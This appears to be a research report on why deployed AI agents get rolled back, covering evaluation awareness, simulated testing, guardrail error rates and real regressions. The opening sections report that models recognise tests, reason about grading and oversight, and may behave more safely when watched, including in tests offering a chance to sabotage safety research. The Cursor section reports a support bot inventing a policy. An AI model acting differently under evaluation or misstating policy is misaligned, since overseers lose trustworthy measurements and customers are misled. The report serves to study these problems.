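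Williams and colleagues showed conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

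The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for a broader category of reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and up to 76% of tests. For all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

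The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined which features of a test reveal to a model that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between an unrealistic environment, such as a tool with obviously fake replies, and an unusual task. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran it on ordinary tasks from the institute's own work. Three Claude models could barely tell these sessions from real ones. The most accurate was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

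The models recognised the tests much more easily when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. They often cited the unusual sensitivity of the situation, which better mocks cannot change. As Souly and colleagues argue, such a test can still be representative if real users set the same tasks, because those tasks would arouse the same suspicion in production.

A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 said, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models often continued the task anyway and later reasoned as though it were real. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, so it cannot tell whether awareness of the test prevented any. These models date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable ones to recognise such tests more easily.

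Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, describes two studies with different results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of several open models, or removed such remarks, and found little effect on the answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers explicitly told models that a prompt was part of an evaluation, and almost all the models became less biased. Most tests give much weaker cues, so this result is better evidence that models can adjust their behaviour than that they usually do.

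Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning may also miss part of the effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test. However, OpenAI found that metagaming increased during part of o3's training, while the rate of misbehaviour in one test scenario ended close to where it started.

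The distortion depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much it changes its behaviour when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of live conversations, recognises a fraction a of tests, and reduces its misbehaviour by a fraction c in those tests. The measured rate will be p × (1 − ac). If the model recognises 20% of tests and halves its misbehaviour in them, the measured rate will be 10% too low. If it recognises every test and still halves its misbehaviour, the rate will be 50% too low. If it recognises every test but does not change its behaviour, there is no distortion.

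Test awareness is probably a small problem for the bank. A model is unlikely to quote overdraft fees more carefully in a test, and questions copied from real enquiries contain few cues that they are part of one. Awareness also probably doesn't explain OpenAI's error on calculator hacking, since GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. It matters more in tests of fraud, deception or dangerous requests, where the task itself looks like a test and the model may have learned which answer its developers want.

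### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank, a digital bank whose largest market is Brazil, published *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed comparison of simulated tests with live results for a customer service agent. The agent answers questions about the delivery of bank cards, and its latest version could also update a customer's delivery address. Two of the paper's 16 authors work at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator used in the study, so the company had an interest in a favourable result.

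Snowglobe uses language models to play customers with different goals and writing styles. It never contacts Nubank's real systems. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and generates a suitable reply. It tries to keep these replies consistent within a conversation, so that an address does not change between two lookups unless the agent has changed it.

The researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent that Nubank had deployed. A language model judged every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. For comparison, the researchers also built a simpler simulator by prompting one model to play the customer and another to play the tools. The table shows the average failure rate over the five points.

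| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, and its correlation was slightly negative. Yet both simulators' failure rates differed from the real ones by an average of a little under six percentage points. A simulator can therefore estimate each version's failure rate moderately well and still lead a bank to choose the wrong version.

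Four versions are too few to establish that Snowglobe's rankings are reliable. It put five of the six pairs in the right order, but a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Its simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles a wider range of requests about cards. The starting version had a 22% rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff. Three of its four revisions increased that rate to between 29% and 34%, and the fourth reduced it to 16%. In a live A/B test against the old card-delivery agent, the share of customers who completed their request without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the successor. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage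 of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.7 points higher.

These gains are large, but the new agent also did more than the old one, so the A/B test cannot show how much of the improvement came from simulation. A later test is more informative because it changed only the model and its setup. The researchers used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, with reasoning enabled. The simulations revealed a serious weakness in this model, which failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team reduced these failures by improving the prompt. In the live test, the share of customers who managed without a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

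Nubank tested two versions live after screening, and both did well. But it did not test the rejected versions live, so nobody knows how many of them real customers would have liked. A bank could check this cheaply by following the recommendation of Zhou and colleagues to compare many agents in simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

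Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations did not test the real back-end systems, delays, data that persists between conversations, or the side effects of an action. Even if the agent sent a correctly formed request to change an address, the test could not show whether the database would accept it, how long that would take, or whether a new card would go to the old address.

### Which failures more realistic tests can reveal

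More realistic tests help most with failures, such as misstated tool results, that are fairly common, appear in the text of a reply and depend on information the developer can save. OpenAI's analysis suggests that a better environment could have reduced its largest forecasting error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, but this applies to a new model that takes over an existing product. For a first launch, the bank would have to rely on simulated customers, and the Nubank results support using them to choose between versions more than to predict how often the agent will fail.

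Testing for failures in the bank's own systems requires a working copy of the database, with invented customers and deliberate faults, such as an update that succeeds but reports an error. This is more work than mocking individual tools, but the bank doesn't have to build everything at once. As a compromise, *Gecko* (2026) runs the read-only tools in a customer-service benchmark against the benchmark's actual database and simulates the tools that change records. In the retail part, six of the 13 tools were read-only. The bank could similarly let its agent read from a copy of real records. This would reveal the agent's confusion over home and mailing addresses, but not the timeout.

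Even a good copy of the database will not reproduce the load of a million conversations a day. An agent that looks up a record three times in each conversation, when once would do, causes no trouble in a small test. In production it adds two million unnecessary lookups a day, which could slow the database enough to cause timeouts. A staged rollout may not reveal this at 1% of traffic, when the agent adds only 20,000 extra lookups a day.

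Making tests more realistic also does little to catch very rare failures, because the number of tests limits which ones can be found. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At the bank, such a behaviour could occur up to five times a day if each conversation has one reply. Even in a realistic test, graders or auditors find only what they look for.

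The bank can prevent some of these failures without predicting them. For example, if every request to change an address carries a unique reference number, the database can ignore a request repeated after a timeout, whatever the agent does.

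## What guardrails catch and what they let through

A guardrail can catch a failure only if the information it checks reveals one. A content filter checks text, so it can recognise abuse or a card number in a reply. But the text alone doesn't show whether a promised refund within 90 days matches the company's policy, or whether an account balance is going to its owner or to a stranger. A content filter can therefore miss some cases of leaked customer data and hallucination, the two most common reasons for rollbacks in Sinch's survey.

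### Which control could catch which failure

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes 15 kinds of failure, several of which raise no error signal. For example, the model may state something false in fluent prose, or its output may have a valid format but break a business rule, and the software keeps running normally. A control can detect such a failure only if it has something to compare the output with.

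| Failure | What the text alone does not reveal | Control that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, or a full card number in a reply | Nothing | Content filter |
| A false refund rule | The company's real policy | Check against the policy document |
| Another customer's balance | Whose account it is | Access rules in the database |
| Permitted steps that add up to harm | What happened earlier | Limits that span several steps, or human approval |

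Access rules are the natural choice for preventing leaks because they don't depend on what the agent writes. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested a guard for web applications that settles 88% to 90% of its decisions with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. The fixed rules stopped all the improper requests in the test but missed a response that leaked data, which the language model caught by inspecting the response. A bank would therefore want to check what its database returns as well as what the agent asks for.

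The guard also blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests. The 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful blocks is therefore 0.22%. At that rate, the bank could see as many as 2,200 wrongful blocks a day if each conversation involved one request.

Many firms lack such controls. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by a security vendor, of 202 technology and security leaders. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted, and 32.7% gave agents no more access than they needed. Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have too much access. A firm could therefore sincerely call its guardrails mature and still lack the control best suited to the most common reason for a rollback.

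Harm from a series of permitted steps is harder to prevent. For example, the bank's agent might change a customer's address and order a replacement card an hour later. The bank permits both actions, so a guardrail that checks each one separately would allow them, but together they could send a card to a thief. The bank could delay new cards for a few days after a change of address, or have an employee approve them. Filters also can't fix a lack of auditability, another common reason for rollbacks in the survey, because it is a record-keeping problem.

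### Two chatbots that stated a false policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

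The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. A year later, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this argument, which it called "a remarkable submission", to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

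Little is known about the safeguards on Air Canada's chatbot. The airline gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the false statement may have come from a script rather than a language model. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Comparing the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to would have revealed the contradiction.

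The second case certainly involved a language model. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were being logged out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the news spread quickly among developers and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

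Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologising and saying that the company used AI-assisted responses as the "first filter" for support email. The logouts appear to have come from a software bug, which the company fixed. It also refunded the user and began labelling AI replies, which tells customers that they are reading an AI's answer but doesn't make the answer more accurate. In the quoted comments, Truell does not say whether any guardrail had checked Sam's email.

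Cursor's false policy would have been harder to catch than Air Canada's if Cursor had no document on the subject. A check that looks only for contradictions would pass an invented rule on a subject the documents do not cover. A stricter check could block every rule the documents do not support, but it would also block true statements that nobody had written down.

Neither case is a documented rollback. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot, and Cursor continued to use AI for support email.

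### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even when a filter can recognise a violation, most of the conversations it blocks may be harmless. Suppose that 0.1% of the bank's one million daily conversations break its rules, and that a filter detects 95% of violations but also blocks 1% of harmless conversations. It will catch 950 of the 1,000 violations and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only 950 of its 10,940 blocks, about 9%, will be correct.

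The filter is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber violations by almost a thousand to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrongful blocks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example in which a defence detects 90% of attacks. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of its interventions that are correct from 8.3% to 47.4%.

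Checks against source records have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluated language models that look for false references in academic papers. If 2% of references were false, only 4% of those flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false. A bank that used a similar check on every statement about fees might mostly hold back correct answers.

One solution is to check only the conversations where violations are more common and more harmful. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 daily violations occur among its 10,000 requests to change an address. Applied only to these requests, the same filter would catch 95 violations and wrongly block 99 customers, so about half of its blocks would be correct. The bank would need other controls for the 900 violations that occur elsewhere.

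The bank can also adjust the filter's threshold. Many filters score each conversation and block those above a chosen value. Suppose the scores of harmless and violating conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate above. Moving the threshold would then have these effects each day.

| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongful blocks | Correct share of blocks |
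|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 600 | 400 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 811 | 189 | 999 | 45% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

As a guardrail is made stricter, each additional violation it catches comes with more wrongful blocks. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds about 65 wrongful blocks for each additional violation caught, and raising it from 1% to 5% adds about 1,000. The first change is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than 65 times as much damage as a wrongful block, which is plausible for a leaked account but not for a rude reply.

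Language models that act as guardrails make the same trade-off, even if nobody sets a threshold. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had several models judge 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, such as running a command, of which 560 should have been blocked and 379 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the harmful actions and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. In another run, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4% but raised false alarms on 20%. Something besides the model contributed to this difference, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had a false-alarm rate of under 2%. A bank that changes its judge model, or even how it presents cases to the model, should measure both error rates again.

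Wrongful blocks can also force a reversal. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the bank would turn away about 300,000 legitimate requests a month, and complaints might lead its managers to loosen the filter or withdraw the agent. Filters can also malfunction, as content filters at Microsoft have.

If the bank sent flagged conversations to employees instead of blocking them, and each review took three minutes, the 10,940 daily flags would require about 550 hours of work a day, or roughly 70 full-time staff. A test score can hide this work if it counts referring a case to a person as catching it. In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they did not, so a firm without reviewers should expect the higher rate.

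A second automated check is cheaper. *SIRF* (2026) describes a live content-control system in which a newer model rechecks items flagged by an older one and releases those it confidently judges harmless. The newer model released about 20% of the items that the older one had wrongly flagged, although the paper omits absolute volumes and confidence intervals. A similar improvement would spare the bank's customers about 2,000 wrongful blocks a day.

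### How guardrail models perform on unfamiliar data

The filter with 95% detection and 1% false alarms is hypothetical, and guardrails often do worse on unfamiliar data. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on examples based on more than 150 real safety policies. For each policy rule, a language model wrote examples that broke it and similar examples that complied. The finance examples covered topics such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. The false-alarm rates below are estimated from the published scores, assuming the finance test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

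| Guardrail, finance examples | Violations missed | False alarms, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 14% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 1% |
| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 24% | under 1% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 47% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 39% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 17% | 74% |

Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the violations in finance, partly because it mainly looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. But it also caught only 11% to 13% of violations in the social media categories, which are closer to its purpose.

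Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails generally err towards missing violations, except for the two LlamaGuard models with high false-alarm rates. The safe examples were deliberately similar to the unsafe ones, so ordinary questions about overdraft fees would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company, but the test included none of its products.

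Newer models do better on general content. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and took the safe prompts from real conversations. The best model, PolyGuard-8B, had an F1 score of 91% on prompts. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. If both shares were 91%, the model would miss 9% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flag about 12% of safe ones, because 57% of the test prompts were unsafe. At the bank, a 12% false-alarm rate would mean about 120,000 wrongful blocks a day.

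Most of the models did worse on replies than on prompts, and the best F1 score for replies was 86%. A customer-service agent's leaks or false promises would appear in its replies. The prompts in Wu and colleagues' test came from public datasets, so some of the models may have been trained on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), even the guardrail that generalised best was 6.5 percentage points less accurate on newly written prompts than on published ones.

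A guardrail trained for a narrow task can do much better. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its system missed 1.6% of 369 violations it had not seen before and raised one false alarm on 238 harmless items. A general model without task-specific training missed 15% and raised false alarms on 36%. But the developers tested their own product, and 238 harmless items are too few to estimate its false alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in 238 is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3%, or about 23,000 wrongful blocks a day at the bank.

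Buyers often cannot make even this rough calculation. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Only three had a usable false-alarm rate, and the conditions of measurement differed among those three.

### Whether additional layers multiply protection

Firms often respond to imperfect filters by adding more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, known as defence in depth, as standard in safety-critical fields such as nuclear power. If two filters each miss 5% of violations and fail independently, together they miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%. The bank's missed violations would fall from 50 a day to two or three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the multiplication depends on this independence.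 If both filters miss exactly the same cases, the bank still misses 50 a day.

If two filters each miss 5% of cases, the share that both miss is 0.25% + φ × 4.75%, where φ is the correlation between their misses. φ is 0 for independent filters and 1 for filters that miss the same cases, and most real pairs fall in between.

Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

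In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

A model that checks another model's answers may miss errors that both make. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. If the bank's agent misreads an ambiguous rule about overdraft fees, a second model might well misread it the same way. Giving the second model the correct fee from the database would make this less likely.

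Both studies measured which wrong answer the models chose, whereas Yang directly measured how often two guardrails miss the same violation. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a judge with one from another company helped little or not at all. Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 when referrals to a person counted as misses. With that correlation, the bank's two filters would both miss 2.3% of violations, or about 23 a day. The second filter would roughly halve the misses, whereas multiplying the two miss rates gives a twentyfold reduction.

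Combining different kinds of control worked much better. Yang paired a judge with 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Apparently, the harmful actions that matched none of the rules' patterns were not especially hard for the judge.

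An independent check can still miss many harmful actions. The rules missed 52.9% of them on a set of cases mostly about cloud computing, which the rules did not cover well, compared with about 6% on the other two sets. Even so, if rules missed 52.9% of the bank's violations independently of its first filter, adding them would reduce the daily misses from 50 to about 26. That is nearly as good as adding a second AI filter that misses only 5% by itself but shares many of the first one's errors.

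A layer's own accuracy can be a poor guide to its value. Yang added cloud-related rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three AI judges would have missed. A bank would learn more by testing all its guardrails together and counting what gets through.

The evidence is limited because the test cases came from a single project and nobody was actively trying to defeat the guardrails. Yang found no detectable correlation between the errors of the rules and the judges in the main data, but did not establish that they were independent. The errors overlapped considerably more on another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases.

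Adding layers also adds false alarms if any single layer can block a conversation. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless conversations will together block 1.99% if their errors are independent, or about 19,900 customers a day. Correlated errors would lower that number, because the filters would wrongly block many of the same customers. If the bank instead blocks a conversation only when both filters flag it, and their errors are independent, wrongful blocks would fall to about 100 a day, but missed violations would rise from 50 to about 98.

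### Why a rollback can follow even if guardrails work

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes measuring a control's effect by running the same task many times with and without it. If P₀ is the probability of a bad outcome without the control and P₁ the probability with it, the control's effectiveness is 1 − P₁/P₀. This is negative if the control makes the bad outcome more likely. The bank's filter has an effectiveness of 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%.

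Guardrails can perform very well by this measure. In Yang's tests, the rules and one judge together stopped 98.7% of the harmful actions, and the rules and all four judges missed only two of the 560. The tests used prepared cases rather than live traffic, but they are good evidence that guardrails can prevent many of the failures they can detect.

A rollback may still follow, because one serious failure can be enough to cause it. Suppose each violation that gets past the bank's filter has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident that makes the managers withdraw the agent. Without the filter, 1,000 violations a day would lead to a withdrawal after about 10 days on average. If the filter stopped 95% of them, the remaining 50 a day would lead to a withdrawal after about 200 days on average, but the chance of one within a year would still be 84%. In a survey like Sinch's, the bank would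 probably report a rollback with or without the filter.

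## Changes made after launch

When a company approves an AI system for release, its tests apply to one configuration of model, prompt, tools and settings. The live system soon differs from that configuration because people keep changing its parts, often without releasing a new model. At the bank, many of these people work outside the team that runs the agent, and some work for other companies.

| What can change | Who controls it | What could go wrong at the bank |
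|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's own team | A new line asking for short replies removes the exceptions to a fee |
| Default settings, such as reasoning time | The agent's team, or the supplier if the team leaves them unset | The agent handles complicated disputes less carefully |
| Memory and caching | Whoever wrote the agent's software | The agent forgets which address the customer meant |
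| Retrieved documents | Other departments, which may not know that the agent reads them | The agent quotes a draft policy |
| Tools and databases | Other engineering teams | An update fails because somebody renamed a field |
| Guardrail models | The guardrail vendor | Wrongful blocks increase overnight |
| Hardware and serving software | The model supplier or a cloud company | Some replies contain garbled text |
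| The model | The model supplier | Replies arrive in a format that the bank's software cannot read |

Most of these changes are small, but there are many of them. If the bank's agent is changed twice a week and each change has a 1% chance of ending in a reversal, the chance of at least one reversal within a year is about 65% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴). Guardrails lower that chance only if they stop the specific fault a change introduces, and adjusting a guardrail is itself a change that could end in a reversal.

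### The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes did not affect the API through which other firms pay to use the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show them how to raise the effort, but most kept the default.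 The company reverted the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off. The tests had shown some loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

The caching bug appeared on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available. It also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires when the user is inactive, so a user who returns after an hour has to wait while the system reprocesses the whole conversation. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that reprocessing a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

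Anthropic meant to shorten these conversations by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits early.

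This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the fault appeared only after an hour's pause between messages, and few tests include a pause that long. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, then fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

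Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing and the company's chosen evaluations had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company reverted the change on 20 April.

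A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 80% of its test tasks before a change and 77% after it. With 500 tasks per version, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. One bad result among many evaluations can also be a fluke, but this drop appeared in both models, and removing a line from a prompt takes little effort.

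Guardrails would have been little help with any of these changes, because a forgetful or curt reply does not break a rule.

### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

The lower default affected everyone who had not chosen an effort level, while the caching bug affected only people who returned to an idle session. The two problems overlapped for 12 days. From 10 to 16 April none of the three changes was causing trouble, and then the word limits took effect. Some users might have had a forgetful assistant one day and a normal one the next, while a user who had raised the effort level and never returned to an idle session might have noticed nothing until mid-April. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

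The same thing could easily happen at the bank. Suppose 1% of conversations lead to a complaint, which is 10,000 complaints a day, and that this number normally varies by 10% from day to day. A change that doubles the complaint rate in 5% of conversations adds 500 complaints a day, a 5% rise that is within the normal variation. The bank will notice that complaints in the affected conversations have doubled from 500 to 1,000 only if it knows which conversations to count separately.

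Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problem at first, partly because some used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues also made the problem harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version, but that alone might not have revealed this bug.

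Some users had better evidence than a general impression. Stella Laurenzo's published audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but one would expect this shift from a model that reasons less and loses its earlier reasoning.

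### What recurred from Anthropic's 2025 bugs

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described a similar episode. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others.

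Two more bugs began in late August. A configuration error occasionally made the models choose very unlikely tokens, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. New code for choosing tokens also exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the options. Anthropic had removed an older workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault. The company corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes.

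One of these rollbacks seems to have been incomplete at first. In a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had since rolled the update back for that model. The dates match those of the garbled text in Opus 4.1, but the garbled text continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

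The 2025 bugs were all accidents in the infrastructure that runs the models, whereas the lower reasoning effort and the word limits in 2026 were deliberate product decisions. Problems were hard to detect in both years because several faults overlapped, the complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's evaluations did not show what users were reporting. In 2025, this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

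After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. These may have helped, since in 2026 Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in its serving infrastructure. But evaluating the model on live servers would not necessarily test Claude Code's system prompt, its default effort or an idle session. The 2026 promises cover more of the product. Anthropic said it would improve its code review tool, run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines of the prompt. It also promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent. In 2025 it had said that it ordinarily released to small groups first, so it apparently had not done this consistently for product changes.

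OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding assistant, Codex. Tibo and the Codex team reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that they had looked for one large fault behind a rise in complaints but found several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, repeatedly summarizing long conversations reduced accuracy, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers.

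Even this investigation missed a regression that had shipped on 1 October. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, traces it to a security change that altered the settings available to programs started by Codex. The regression produced no obvious error message and appeared only in public builds on certain computers. Fitch reported it in January 2026, and OpenAI then fixed it.

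### Firms that build on another company's model

A bank that rents its model has less control over these changes. In interviews, developers told Pan and colleagues that their prompts, tests and surrounding software become tuned to one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break their agents. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones. Others avoided fine-tuning partly because they would have to pay for it again whenever the model changed.

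A higher average score does not rule out such problems. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name in the request. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
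|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
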